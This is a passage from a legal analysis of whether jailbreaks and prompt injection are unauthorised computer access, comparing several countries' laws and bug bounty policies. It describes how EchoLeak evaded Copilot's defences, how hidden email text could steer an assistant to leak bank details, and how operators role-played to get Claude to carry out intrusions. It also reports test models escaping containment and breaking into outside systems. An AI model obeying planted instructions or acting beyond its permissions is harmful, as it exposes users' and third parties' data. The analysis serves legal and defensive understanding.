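The European Union's *Directive 2013/40/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013) builds on the convention and sets minimum standards for member states' criminal law. Under Article 3, member states must punish intentional access without right to all or part of an information system "where committed by infringing a security measure", at least in cases that are not minor.

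The directive does not define "security measure". The term is broader than "access control", and a provider could reasonably apply it to a filter, though less easily to a trained refusal. But the offence also requires the person to gain access by infringing the measure, and a registered user enters the service by logging in, before any filter checks the prompt.

A prosecutor could respond that the withheld answer is itself a part of the system that the user had no right to reach. The directive's definition of "information system" helps this argument because it includes data that a computer stores, processes, retrieves or transmits for its operation or use. The provider's computer processes and transmits a newly written answer, so the answer fits this wording better than it fits the American definition, which covers information "in the computer". The reading is still strained, because it makes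 every answer a separate part of the system that the user enters by receiving it.

However, the directive's recitals, which explain its purpose but are not binding on their own, support a narrower offence. Under Recital 17, breaking a user policy or terms of service should not lead to criminal liability if that breach is the only reason the access was unauthorised. A provider would therefore have to rely on its filter rather than its ban on jailbreaking. Recital 11 lets countries treat a case as minor if the damage or risk is insignificant, which should protect somebody who merely gets a chatbot to produce an insult.

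The directive sets only a minimum, so member states can go further. France punishes anyone who fraudulently enters or remains in a data-processing system, and its penal code does not mention a security measure. In 2012 the blogger Olivier Laurelli used Google to find thousands of documents that the French food safety agency had meant to keep on a private network. He needed no password because a fault had left them open. The Paris Court of Appeal acquitted him of entering the system unlawfully but convicted him of remaining there, because he had carried on downloading after seeing a login page. France's highest criminal court upheld the conviction in 2015.

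A French prosecutor might argue that a user who keeps rewording a refused request has, like Laurelli, remained in a system knowing they had no permission to be there. But Laurelli had no account on the agency's network, whereas a chatbot subscriber is still allowed to use the service for other requests after a refusal.

### Germany: specially secured data

Germany takes the narrower approach that the convention allows. Under section 202a of its Criminal Code, a person commits an offence if they gain access without authorisation to data that were not intended for them and were specially secured against unauthorised access, and they do so by overcoming that security. The maximum sentence is three years. The section covers only data stored or transmitted in a form people cannot perceive directly, such as electronic data.

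German courts enforce the requirement that data be specially secured. In 2010 the Federal Court of Justice held that copying unencrypted data from a payment card's magnetic strip to make duplicate cards did not violate section 202a. Anyone with an ordinary card reader could read the strip, so the data was not specially secured against reading.

In Germany, a password is enough to make data "specially secured", even if it is easy to find. In 2021 a freelance programmer was investigating a fault for a customer of Modern Solution, a company that connects shops to online marketplaces. He found a database password in plain text in the company's software and used it to open a database with the details of about 700,000 shoppers. The local court in Jülich at first refused to try him because it thought the data were not specially secured. The regional court in Aachen disagreed, and in January 2024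 the Jülich court fined him €3,000.

The user in case C has a good defence under this section. The provider's software wrote the answer for that user and sent it to them, so it is hard to describe the answer as data intended for someone else. A model's refusal also does not secure stored data against access, so a user who gets past it by asking for a story has not bypassed any protection on that data.

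Section 202a applies more easily to a hidden system prompt, which exists before the user asks for it and was not intended for users. The prosecution would still need to prove that the prompt was specially secured. An instruction to the model to keep the text confidential seems too weak, because the same model reads the text and answers the user's questions. An output filter that blocks any reply containing the system prompt would be a better candidate. When lawmakers revised the section in 2007, they wanted to exclude barriers that anyone can get past without much time or technical effort. A filter that takes an expert hours to bypass might therefore qualify, while one that any user can bypass by asking for a translation might not.

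### Japan: identification codes

Japan's 1999 Act on Prohibition of Unauthorized Computer Access ties the offence closely to logins. It protects computers that have an "access control function", which checks an identification code, such as a password or fingerprint, and lifts a restriction on use if the code is correct. A person commits the offence by entering someone else's code over a network, or by entering other information or a command that evades the restriction. The maximum penalty is three years in prison or a fine of one million yen.

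Someone who uses a stolen API key, as in case A, would fall under the rule about other people's codes. In case C, the user has entered their own code and the computer has lifted the restriction. The model's refusal is separate from the code check, since no password would make the model less likely to refuse. A fictional frame is "information", but it does not evade a restriction that an identification code controls.

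A filter that the provider relaxes for vetted customers, as Anthropic does with Mythos, is harder to classify. In a sense, an approved customer's login lifts a restriction that still applies to everyone else. If a user of Fable, the public version, words a request to get past the strict filter, a Japanese prosecutor could argue that the user has evaded a restriction that only an approved customer's code should lift.

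A 2005 judgment gives this argument some support. Kazuo Kawai, a researcher at Kyoto University, had altered the data that a form on a copyright association's website sent to the server, which made the server display a file of personal details. The Tokyo District Court convicted him even though the form asked for no password, and gave him a suspended eight-month prison sentence. It reasoned that the server had an access control function because the normal way to open its files was through a separate program that required a password, and Kawai had avoided that check.

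The comparison with Kawai is imperfect because he obtained an existing file that the password was supposed to protect, whereas the Fable user gets new text from a model that every customer can use. But the judgment shows that a statute built around passwords can apply to someone who was never asked to enter one.

Japanese prosecutors have used a different law against a man who concealed his purpose from chatbots. Police arrested the 25-year-old, from Kawasaki, in May 2024 for making a program similar to ransomware. Japanese newspapers reported that he had little technical training and had asked several chatbots for parts of the program without telling them its purpose. In October 2024 the Tokyo District Court sentenced him to three years in prison, suspended for four years, for creating a computer virus. That offence concerns the program he made, so the court did not need to decide whether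 he had gained unauthorised access to the chatbots.

### The United Kingdom: access without consent

British law is the most favourable to a prosecutor because it does not require the defendant to have got past a barrier. In the mid-1980s Steve Gold and Robert Schifreen used an engineer's login to enter Prestel, an information service run by British Telecom, and looked at Prince Philip's mailbox. Earlier law could deal with some kinds of computer misuse, as Oxford University Press' *Additional chapter computer misuse offences* explains, but there was no offence of unauthorised access, so prosecutors charged the two men with forgery. The prosecution failed, and Parliament then wrote the present offence.

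Prosecutors argued that Gold and Schifreen had made a "false instrument" when Prestel's computer briefly held an engineer's login details to check them. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, rejected this argument in 1988 in *R v Gold and Schifreen*. The forgery statute covered recorded or stored information, and the judges ruled that keeping a login in memory for an instant did not count as recording or storing it. A chatbot's reply is also in the server's memory only briefly before it reaches the user, although many providers then save the conversation.

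Parliament responded with the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*. Under section 1, a person commits an offence by causing a computer "to perform any function" with intent to secure access to a program or data held in any computer. The access must be unauthorised, and the person must know this at the time. The person need not overcome any security or actually gain access. In 2005 a London magistrates' court convicted Daniel Cuthbert, a security consultant, for typing a web address meant to reach folders outside the public part of a charity's donation site. He obtained nothing, and said he had been checking whether the site was genuine.

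Section 17 defines the terms broadly. Securing access includes copying data, having it output from the computer, and using a program, which includes causing the program to run. Every prompt makes the provider's computer run a model, so the user has secured access to a program. A prosecutor would not have to show that the answer existed beforehand or that the user entered a new area. The dispute is about consent. Access is unauthorised if the person is not entitled to control "access of the kind in question" and does not have consent to it from someone who is.

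The House of Lords interpreted those words in 1999, when the United States sought to extradite a man called Allison. His accomplice, Joan Ojomo, worked for American Express in Florida. She was allowed to open the customer accounts assigned to her, but she also opened others and passed on details that the group used to forge cards. The Lords held that her permission to open some accounts did not extend to the rest, rejecting a lower court's view that she was authorised because she had permission to view data of that kind. They also held that permission had to cover the kind of access as well as the data. For example, an employee with permission to read a record does not necessarily have permission to alter it.

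*Allison* clearly applies to case E, in which a customer gets a neighbour's gas bill through the supplier's assistant. It also puts the user in case D at risk of liability, because a system prompt is data held in a computer and the builder has not consented to its release. The user may object that the builder gave the text to a model that answers questions, but section 1 can apply even where no permission check protects the text.

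To apply the decision to case C, the prosecution would have to show that running the model with a deceptive story is a different kind of access from the use the provider has consented to. A provider could point to its terms, which forbid users to get round its safety measures. The defence would reply that *Allison* was about which records a person could open and what they could do with them, whereas every prompt uses the same model in the same way and the provider objects only to the reply. The defence's reading seems better, but no appeal court has applied section 17 to a chatbot.

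British courts have sometimes limited consent according to purpose. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), a teenager sent about five million e-mails to a company that had dismissed him. The judges accepted that a company with an e-mail address consents to receiving messages, but not to messages sent to disrupt its system. The case concerned the separate offence of impairing a computer, whereas a jailbreak leaves the service working normally. *Lennon* still shows that a British court may ask why a person used a system that was open to them, as American courts may no longer do under *Van Buren*.

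The knowledge requirement protects many users. A novelist who does not realise that the provider meant to withhold a scene cannot know that the access is unauthorised. The prosecution's case is much stronger against someone who has read the terms, asked for malware, been refused 20 times and then invented a story to get it. Even then, the user might honestly believe that a paid account lets them ask for anything the model will write.

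The offence's original justification also fits jailbreaks poorly. Wilson (2019), in *Computer (Mis)use and the Law*, writes that the offence's supporters presented hacking as a kind of digital trespass that compromised the integrity of a computer, program or system. A user who gets a withheld answer does not change the model. However, judges would start from the words of section 1, which are broad enough to cover conduct that the supporters did not have in mind.

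The government has been reviewing the Computer Misuse Act since 2021. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said it was considering a defence for researchers who look for security flaws. On 12 October 2026 it announced protections against the risks of more powerful AI (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). Muncaster reported that these included "tweaks to legislation" (*UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, 2026). That phrase does not commit ministers to changing the act, and a defence for researchers would leave the definition of unauthorised access the same for everyone else.

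### China: the Alien Chat prosecution

Chinese courts have convicted people for writing prompts that got round a model's limits, but the offence was obscenity. In May 2023 two men, whom most Chinese newspapers call Wang and Li, began developing Alien Chat, an app that used a foreign company's language model to offer young people companionship from AI characters. They launched it that June and promoted it by ranking popular characters and rewarding the users who created them, according to the Yangtse Evening Post (扬子晚报) report *“国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判，法院改判两被告人犯制作、传播淫秽物品牟利罪，刑期未变* (2026). About 116,000 people registered, and some 24,000 of them paid a total of more than 3.6 million yuan.

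Police arrested both men in April 2024 after a user complained, and the app closed. Investigators examined 12,495 chats from a random sample of 150 paying users and classed 3,618, or 29%, as obscene. Of the 150 users, 141 had at least one obscene chat. In September 2025 the Xuhui District People's Court in Shanghai convicted the men of producing obscene material for profit. It sentenced Wang to four years in prison and Li to 18 months.

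The court found that the developers had written and revised their system prompts "to bypass the ethical constraints" of the model, as translated in the South China Morning Post's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026). This was a main reason for convicting them of producing the material, according to 刘's Beijing News report, *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变* (2026). Although the users had typed the messages and the model had written the replies, the court treated the developers as the makers of the text because their system prompts had made it possible for the model to keep writing obscene replies.

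Kilovaty treats bypassing a model's restrictions as the unlawful entry, while the Shanghai court used the bypass as evidence of who was responsible for the content. The foreign company that built the model was not the victim. Unlike the user in case C, the defendants ran the service and wrote its standing instructions. The customers who chatted with the characters were not defendants.

The authorities disagreed about the charge throughout. Police first investigated the app for illegal use of an information network, which covers setting up online services for unlawful activities. They then detained Wang for producing obscene material. Prosecutors approved his arrest for producing and disseminating obscene material and for the network offence, but charged him only with disseminating it. Unauthorised access is not among the offences 刘 lists as considered at each stage, although Article 285 of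 China's Criminal Law punishes people who break into computers or use other technical means to take data from them.

Both men appealed. At the first hearing, on 14 January 2026, the Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate People's Court adjourned to hear expert evidence on how the technology worked. The defence disputed that the system prompts had caused the obscene replies. Wang's lawyer, Zhou Xiaoyang, argued that an experiment could test the link between a prompt and its results, and asked for one, according to 网易's *大量用户跟AI聊天内容“涉黄”，App开发者、运营者被判刑；二审判决：罪名有调整，刑期不变* (2026). The request was sensible, because the trial court's reasoning would have been weaker if the model had written the same replies without the developers' prompts. An expert chosen by the court testified on 21 May, mainly about whether large models have obvious defects.

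On 3 December 2026 the appeal court changed the offence to producing and disseminating obscene material for profit, and left both sentences unchanged. The ruling is final. The new offence reflects both the trial court's view that the developers made the material and the prosecutors' view that they distributed it. Defence lawyers and relatives told reporters the result but not the judges' reasons, so it is unclear how much weight the appeal court gave to the system prompts.

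A court in Yuyao, in Zhejiang province, has explained its reasoning in a similar case. *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (法治日报 [Legal Daily], 2026) describes how Zheng, a former AI programmer at a large games company, set up a pornographic chatbot with five others. They rewrote system prompts to jailbreak an existing model, created characters for users to choose from and added an image generator. The service opened on a foreign platform in January 2025 and produced more than 370,000 still images, but earned only $24,000.

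The defendants argued that users had chosen the characters and typed the instructions. The court replied that users could act only within a framework the defendants had built, and that the defendants had real control over what the model produced. Zhu Zhanglin, the judge who handled the case, said that a general-purpose model is not in itself a criminal tool, and that the group had turned it into one by repeatedly testing and breaking its safety limits. The court convicted all six of producing obscene material for profit and sentenced them to terms of 37 to 46 months, and none appealed.

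On that reasoning, a developer could be guilty without a jailbreak. If Zheng's group had started with an open model without safety limits, the prosecution would have lost some of its evidence of intent, but the group would still have designed the characters, built the image generator and sold the pictures. But under an access offence, there would have been no restriction to bypass and no outside provider to complain.

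## Prompts that make an AI agent reach someone else's data

Zheng's chatbot, like Alien Chat, produced only text and pictures. An agent can also open files, send messages and operate other software, so a prompt can now give someone access that a permission system should have blocked. Unlike an ordinary jailbreaker, someone who gets an agent to hand over a stranger's e-mail has received another person's stored records, though they may still claim that they didn't enter any system.

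### How planted text gets private data out

Suppose the manager of a block of flats asks an AI assistant to summarise the week's e-mails. One e-mail, from a stranger, contains instructions in white text on a white background for any AI that reads it to search the mailbox for tenants' bank details and send them to the stranger. The manager can't see the instructions, but the assistant receives them. If the assistant follows them, the mail server allows every step because the assistant is logged in as the manager, who is entitled to read those messages and to send e-mail.

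This indirect prompt injection is case F among the test cases, with the assistant as the confused deputy.

The theft is possible only if the assistant has access to private data, reads text from outsiders and can send data out. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". An assistant that reads strangers' e-mail but cannot send anything could not deliver the bank details, though it might still write a misleading summary.

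Criminals have begun to try such attacks. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reported in July that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency. A month later, Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported that criminals were developing tools for these attacks. Khanna cites other examples, including a payment link with full instructions for a $5,000 transfer and instructions for an agent to delete backup folders. Finding hidden text on a web page does not establish that any agent obeyed it.

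### EchoLeak

Security researchers have shown that the method can work against a widely used product. In January 2025 the AI security company Aim Security told Microsoft that a single e-mail could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office workers, leak an employee's private data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, which Aim named EchoLeak, before Aim published it that June, and no attack on a real victim is known.

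Copilot can draw on an employee's e-mail, files and chats. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* explains that Copilot follows strict permission rules, so it should show employees only what they may already see. The attacker needed no account at the company, only the employee's e-mail address, to send an e-mail containing instructions for the model. When the employee later asked about something related, Copilot could fetch that e-mail along with other material, and the model would follow the instructions. Copilot then put private data into the web address of an image, which the employee's software loaded automatically, sending the data to the attacker without a click from anyone.

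*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes several defences that the attack had to get past. Microsoft had a classifier that looked for planted instructions, software that removed outside links from Copilot's replies, and a list of servers that a page could load content from. The e-mail's wording evaded the classifier, and the link was written in an unusual format that the removal software missed. The data left through a Microsoft Teams service that was on the list. EchoLeak was therefore partly a conventional software exploit, and persuading the model was only one step in it.

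The employee was entitled to see the data, so Copilot's permission checks did not fail in the ordinary sense. Aim's researchers, quoted by TechRepublic, objected that an "underprivileged email" should not be able to "relate to privileged data". David C's advice to drop a model's privileges is based on the same idea.

Microsoft rated the flaw critical, and SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Microsoft's advisory used the term "AI command injection". Microsoft wrote that the flaw let an "unauthorized attacker" disclose information. Its advisories use that phrase for an attacker who needs no account, so it is not an opinion about the CFAA.

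### Who accesses the computer in case F

If somebody used a flaw like EchoLeak against a real company, a prosecutor would not have to show which parts of Copilot were off limits to the attacker, who had no permission to use any of it. The employee's mailbox is also behind a login, so it is closed to strangers even under Kerr's narrow rule. The prosecutor would have more difficulty showing that the attacker accessed a computer, and did so intentionally. The access could be attributed to the person who planted the text, the innocent user, the model or the company that operates the assistant.

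Of those who might be liable, the model is the easiest to rule out. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, and in August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held in the Perplexity case that this word covers people and organisations, not software. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the court's description of Perplexity's assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". According to the law firm ZwillGen, an agent therefore cannot have the intent the statute requires. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that no federal appeals court had ruled on the CFAA and AI agents before. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the decision survived another challenge from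 Amazon in September.

Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, the assistant is a tool of the manager of the flats, so the manager accessed the mailbox. But the manager committed no offence, having had permission to read the mailbox and never meant to send anything to the stranger.

Perplexity avoided liability because its customers' browsers, not its own servers, communicated with Amazon. Ropes & Gray points out that the court left open what would happen with a different design. Copilot differs because Microsoft's servers fetch the customer's files. Even if a court decided that Microsoft had accessed those files, Microsoft had the customer's permission. A customer who lost data would have a better chance of winning a claim against Microsoft for breach of contract or negligence.

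Khanna wants the law to require companies that deploy agents to take reasonable care against indirect injection. Khanna cites as a model a 2003 settlement between the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, and the clothing company Guess, whose website was vulnerable to SQL injection. The settlement is a weaker precedent than it looks because the Commission accused Guess of making false claims about its security. The settlement would help most against a company that had advertised its agent as safe.

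The planter wanted the data and received it but never logged in to anything. Siva Kumar and colleagues consider this a real obstacle. In an indirect injection, they write, a "benign third party" does the accessing, and does so unintentionally. The user therefore performs the act without sharing the planter's guilty intent.

Khanna reaches a similar conclusion from *Van Buren*. The person planting the instructions puts them in their own web page or e-mail, which the agent is allowed to read, and the agent then uses valid credentials at every step, so nobody has entered part of a computer that was closed to them. Khanna sees the same problem with the CFAA's separate offence of access with intent to defraud, which would otherwise fit the websites that try to extract cryptocurrency.

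This argument would also excuse SQL injection, where the website's own program fetches the records with valid credentials. Federal prosecutors have never accepted that reasoning. Albert Gonzalez's group used SQL injection to get into the networks of payment companies and retailers and steal more than 130 million card numbers. Gonzalez pleaded guilty to conspiring to gain unauthorised access, and in 2010 a federal court sentenced him to 20 years in prison. Because of his plea, no judge had to decide who had accessed the databases.

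*Morris* is a closer but contested precedent. Like a mailbox, Sendmail was open to strangers, and it carried out commands that the worm sent as messages to other people's computers. The Second Circuit treated Robert Morris, not the owners of those computers, as the person who had accessed them. Morris also did not know which machines the worm would reach, so claiming to have had no particular victim in mind probably would not help someone who plants a prompt.

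### Using an innocent person as an instrument

Siva Kumar and colleagues suggest how a court might attribute the access to the person who planted the instructions, by treating the innocent user as "simply a tool or conduit" for those instructions. They raise the idea when discussing attackers who plant text in material that a developer will later use for training, where the go-between may be the model itself. They call it "a novel theory of liability" and are unsure whether a court would accept it.

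The theory is new for AI, but criminal law has long held people responsible for crimes they commit through someone who is unaware of the crime. In *R v Michael*, an English case from 1840, a mother gave her baby's nurse a bottle of laudanum, a form of opium, and told her to give it to the baby as medicine. The nurse thought the baby did not need any and left the bottle on a mantelpiece, where the nurse's five-year-old son found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. The judges upheld the mother's conviction for murder, although the nurse had not followed her instructions and the mother had never asked the boy to do anything.

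Section 2(b) of the US federal criminal code is a general rule of this kind. A person who "willfully causes an act to be done" is punishable as if they had done it, provided the act would be an offence if that person or another performed it directly. According to the official notes to the 1948 version, the rule covers someone who acts through an "innocent agent or instrumentality".

Section 2(b) is different from aiding and abetting, which would not apply here. *A Legal Risk Taxonomy for Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists, as one element of aiding and abetting, that someone committed the underlying offence. The manager of the flats has committed no offence, so the stranger cannot have abetted one.

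The stranger caused the assistant to open the manager's mailbox and copy the bank details. The test is whether this would have been an offence if the stranger had done it directly, and that would plainly have been access without authorisation. A defence lawyer could argue that the assistant's act was authorised because the manager had given it access to the whole mailbox, but the manager's permission does not extend to the stranger.

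Prosecutors have won convictions in cases where victims triggered the intrusion themselves. Luis Mijangos, a Californian, disguised malicious software as popular songs, and his victims opened the files on their own computers. He pleaded guilty to computer hacking and wiretapping, and in 2011 a federal judge sentenced him to six years in prison.

Khanna has a better objection, about causation. What Khanna calls "the agent's autonomous decision-making" comes between the planted text and the harm, and a model may ignore an instruction one day and follow it the next. Mijangos's software, by contrast, did what he had programmed it to do. Unpredictability should not excuse someone who planted text to get data and got it, just as the nurse's change of plan did not excuse the mother. Unpredictability matters more when the agent does something the attacker neither wanted nor foresaw. If text meant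 to trigger a small payment led an agent to forward a folder of medical records, a prosecutor would struggle to prove that the attacker wilfully caused the leak.

The intent requirement also protects people who plant text harmlessly. Khanna opens an article with an instruction for any AI reading it to find the article insightful. An assistant that obeyed would produce a flattering summary, but Khanna would not have obtained information from anyone's computer. The same applies, for the access offence, to a job candidate who hides an instruction in a CV.

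Case F is therefore probably a violation if the assistant delivers private data to the planter, and the argument for a violation is much stronger than for an ordinary jailbreak. But no court appears to have applied section 2(b) to planted text. Section 2(b) is also a rule of criminal law, so a company that sues a planter may not be able to rely on it.

If the planted text makes an agent delete a company's backups, the prosecutor can use the CFAA's transmission offence, which covers a person who "causes" a damaging transmission. Siva Kumar and colleagues see a difficulty here too, because the innocent user is arguably the one who transmits the code. Khanna also doubts that the offence covers transmitting ordinary sentences, the question that arose in *MBTA v. Anderson*. Stealing the tenants' bank details would fall outside the offence in any case, because copying data does not count as damage.

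Some other statutes address indirect access more explicitly. Under California's section 502, a person who "causes, by any means, the access of a computer" in one jurisdiction from another counts as having accessed it personally. Section 1 of Britain's Computer Misuse Act also fits, because someone who plants a prompt that makes the manager's assistant search the mailbox has caused a computer to perform a function. The offence doesn't require that person to have logged in.

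### The espionage campaign of 2025

The agent in case F works for the victim. Attackers can also use a false story to get their own agent to help them break into other people's computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September that year and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

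Anthropic had trained Claude to avoid harmful behaviour, so the operators posed as employees of legitimate cybersecurity firms and told Claude that it was taking part in defensive testing. They also split the attack into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate on its own. Anthropic calls role-play "the key", but splitting up the work must have helped too, because a request to check whether a login works gives a model little reason to refuse.

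Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, it spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a flaw and writing code to exploit it, while a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, it logged in to a database with stolen credentials, created a hidden account for later use, copied data and sorted it by intelligence value. The operator then approved which data to take. Claude sometimes reported credentials that did not work or presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its results.

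This is Anthropic's own account. The company did not name the victims or publish technical traces that would let outsiders check it.

Persuading Claude and breaking into the targets were separate acts. The persuasion resembles case C, the ordinary jailbreak, in that it broke Anthropic's rules but did not by itself give access to any other organisation's files. The intrusions are plainly the crime, because the operators had no permission to enter the targets' networks. They got in by exploiting software flaws, then used stolen credentials to go further. They would have been just as guilty if Claude had helped without being told a story.

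The false story still has some legal importance as evidence. Penetration testing is lawful because the owner permits it, and the operators lied about having that permission. Similarly, a burglar might tell a locksmith that he has lost the keys to a house. A locksmith who believes him is innocent. The burglar's crime is entering the house, not fooling the locksmith, but the lie helps to show that he knew he had no right to go in.

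The access is easier to attribute here than in case F, because the operators chose the targets and approved each escalation. On the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, Claude was their tool, so they could not blame it for the steps in between. Anthropic's position is similar to Perplexity's. Claude supplied instructions, but the commands seem to have run on testing machines the group controlled.

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs the Attorney General to prioritise CFAA cases against anyone who uses AI to "illegally access or damage a computer without authorization" (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, *AI Gone Rogue*, 2026). The order applies only to access that is already illegal, so it does not turn jailbreaks into crimes.

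### Intrusions that nobody directed

Intent is much harder to establish when no person chose the target. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing for hacking ability, with reduced safeguards, had escaped from a closed test environment and then broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI software company. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests, after a configuration error left the models connected to the internet.

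Cohen and colleagues point out that no court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes an intrusion. They suggest that a company which disables safeguards while leaving an external connection in place could be charged under section 1030(a)(5)(B), the offence of recklessly causing damage. But that offence also requires intentional access to a computer without authorisation, and recklessness is enough only for the resulting damage. A company that believed its models could not reach outside systems did not obviously intend them to access any.

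Cohen and colleagues also rely on *Morris*, because the worm spread without further direction from its creator. But Morris wrote the worm to enter other people's computers and released it for that purpose. Section 2(b) would not help a prosecutor either, since it applies only to someone who wilfully causes the act.

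## How security teams handle jailbreak reports and good-faith testing

No court has ruled on whether an ordinary jailbreak is unauthorised access, but AI companies have to classify each one reported to them. Many software companies run a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to report security flaws privately. A company that regarded jailbreaks as security flaws would presumably pay for reports of them, but many do not. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined the policies of 264 vendors. The vendors generally accepted reports about data access, authorisation and model copying, but frequently excluded jailbreaks. More than a third had no channel for reports, and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI-related risks.

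### What the public bounties exclude

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all leave ordinary jailbreaks out of their main public bounties. In its May 2026 policy, Anthropic limits its security bounty to flaws in its "infrastructure and code", and asks people to send jailbreaks to a separate e-mail address. OpenAI opened an additional public bounty in March 2026 for safety problems that do not qualify as security vulnerabilities, but it also excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI's examples of excluded jailbreaks are those that make a model use rude language or return information anyone could find with a search engine (OpenAI, 2026).

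Google directs jailbreak reports to the feedback function inside each product. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) explains that this function records details, such as the model version, that Google's safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour and retrain the model. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* quotes Google's view that a reward programme is not "the right format for addressing content-related issues". OpenAI similarly considers such cases "complex and not addressable through traditional security fixes", according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

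Both companies exclude jailbreaks because they are hard to fix. A programmer can permanently fix a missing permission check on a website, but a model trained to refuse one fictional frame may still comply when the story changes slightly. Neither company bases the exclusion on a view about computer-crime law, so their rules are only indirect evidence on whether these attacks are unauthorised access.

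Microsoft takes jailbreak reports through its security portal, where the finder labels them "AI derived harm". But under its *Copilot Bounty Program*, reports of content problems, system prompt leaks, and prompt injections that affect only the attacker typically earn nothing. Microsoft also states in its severity classification for AI systems that extracting a system prompt is not a vulnerability. Anthropic publishes its system prompts and does not try to stop Claude from revealing them, but OpenEvidence asked courts to treat its system prompt as a trade secret. OpenAI is in between, since it accepts reports of replies that expose proprietary information about how its models reason.

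### When a prompt becomes a security matter

The companies treat a prompt as a security or abuse problem if it harms another user. Microsoft rates a prompt injection as critical if it lets an attacker take a victim's data or act on their behalf without the victim doing anything. If the victim has to click on something, the rating drops to important. OpenAI accepts reports of planted text that hijacks a victim's agent (case F among the test cases). Google excludes prompt injection as such, but SecurityWeek reports that it pays up to $20,000 for an attack that changes a victim's account or data in a leading product such as Gemini, and an attacker could use prompt injection to do that.

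Microsoft pays less for reports of model manipulation than for reports of access control flaws. In its Copilot bounty programme, the top award for a critical access control flaw is $20,000, compared with $8,000 for "inference manipulation", the category that includes prompt injection.

OpenAI's rules do not exactly follow the engineers' definition of an access control. As the definition would suggest, OpenAI's security bounty covers reports of users reaching data or features beyond their permissions. But reports of ways to evade an account ban go to its safety bounty, although a ban is a decision about who may have access.

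OpenAI also requires an agent hijack to work at least half the time. The forum post calls this threshold far too high, and the objection is a good one for planted text. If assistants obey a planted message one time in ten, an attacker who e-mails it to 1,000 people would still get into about 100 mailboxes. The post, written while OpenAI was running a bounty on GPT-5.5, found that the safety programme had paid for only six reports and that recent payments averaged $250. So few payments could mean that OpenAI's products were already robust, which the post's author thinks most likely, or that few people knew about the programme.

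### Separate bounties for dangerous jailbreaks

A jailbreak can still earn its finder more than most security flaws. In August 2024, Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reported that no technology company had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in chatbot replies. Anthropic was then starting to offer up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests. It offered up to $25,000 in a round announced in May 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), and the forum post lists a later maximum of $35,000. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) doubled its reward for a universal jailbreak in biology from $25,000 to $50,000. The highest standard award for any flaw in Microsoft's Copilot programme is $30,000.

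These programmes are narrow. OpenAI rewards someone who defeats a set biosafety challenge, and Anthropic rewards someone who gets answers to a fixed set of harmful biology questions. Both companies choose the participants and have them sign non-disclosure agreements. Anyone else who finds such a jailbreak in Claude can report it through the form on Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page, which does not mention payment. According to the forum post, Google's rules exclude rewards for getting a model to produce forbidden content. The post argues that Google should at least pay when the content is dangerous.

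Some companies that leave jailbreaks out of their ordinary bounties therefore still consider some jailbreaks harmful. OpenAI and Anthropic pay the most for the few that could help someone build a weapon, and nothing for one that only produces an insult, as in the waiter's speech.

### Identifiers and severity scores

A serious flaw in widely used software normally gets a CVE number, a public identifier from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures catalogue. It also gets a severity score from 0 to 10, which helps customers decide what to fix first. EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, was assigned CVE-2025-32711 and scored 9.3. Jailbreaks usually get neither a number nor a score, and Microsoft gives content problems no severity rating. Outsiders therefore have no common way to tell whether two reports describe the same jailbreak or whether a company has fixed it.

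After Fable 5 returned to service in 2026, Anthropic published a draft severity scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, and opened a programme on the bounty platform HackerOne where researchers can submit them. The scale runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each step is meant to be several times more serious than the last. Anthropic adds up scores for four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have;
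- how many different attacks the same technique works for;
- how little effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack;
- how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

A jailbreak that adds nothing to an attacker's existing tools is rated 0, whatever its other scores. Otherwise, the total of its scores sets a minimum rating, which Anthropic can raise but not lower.

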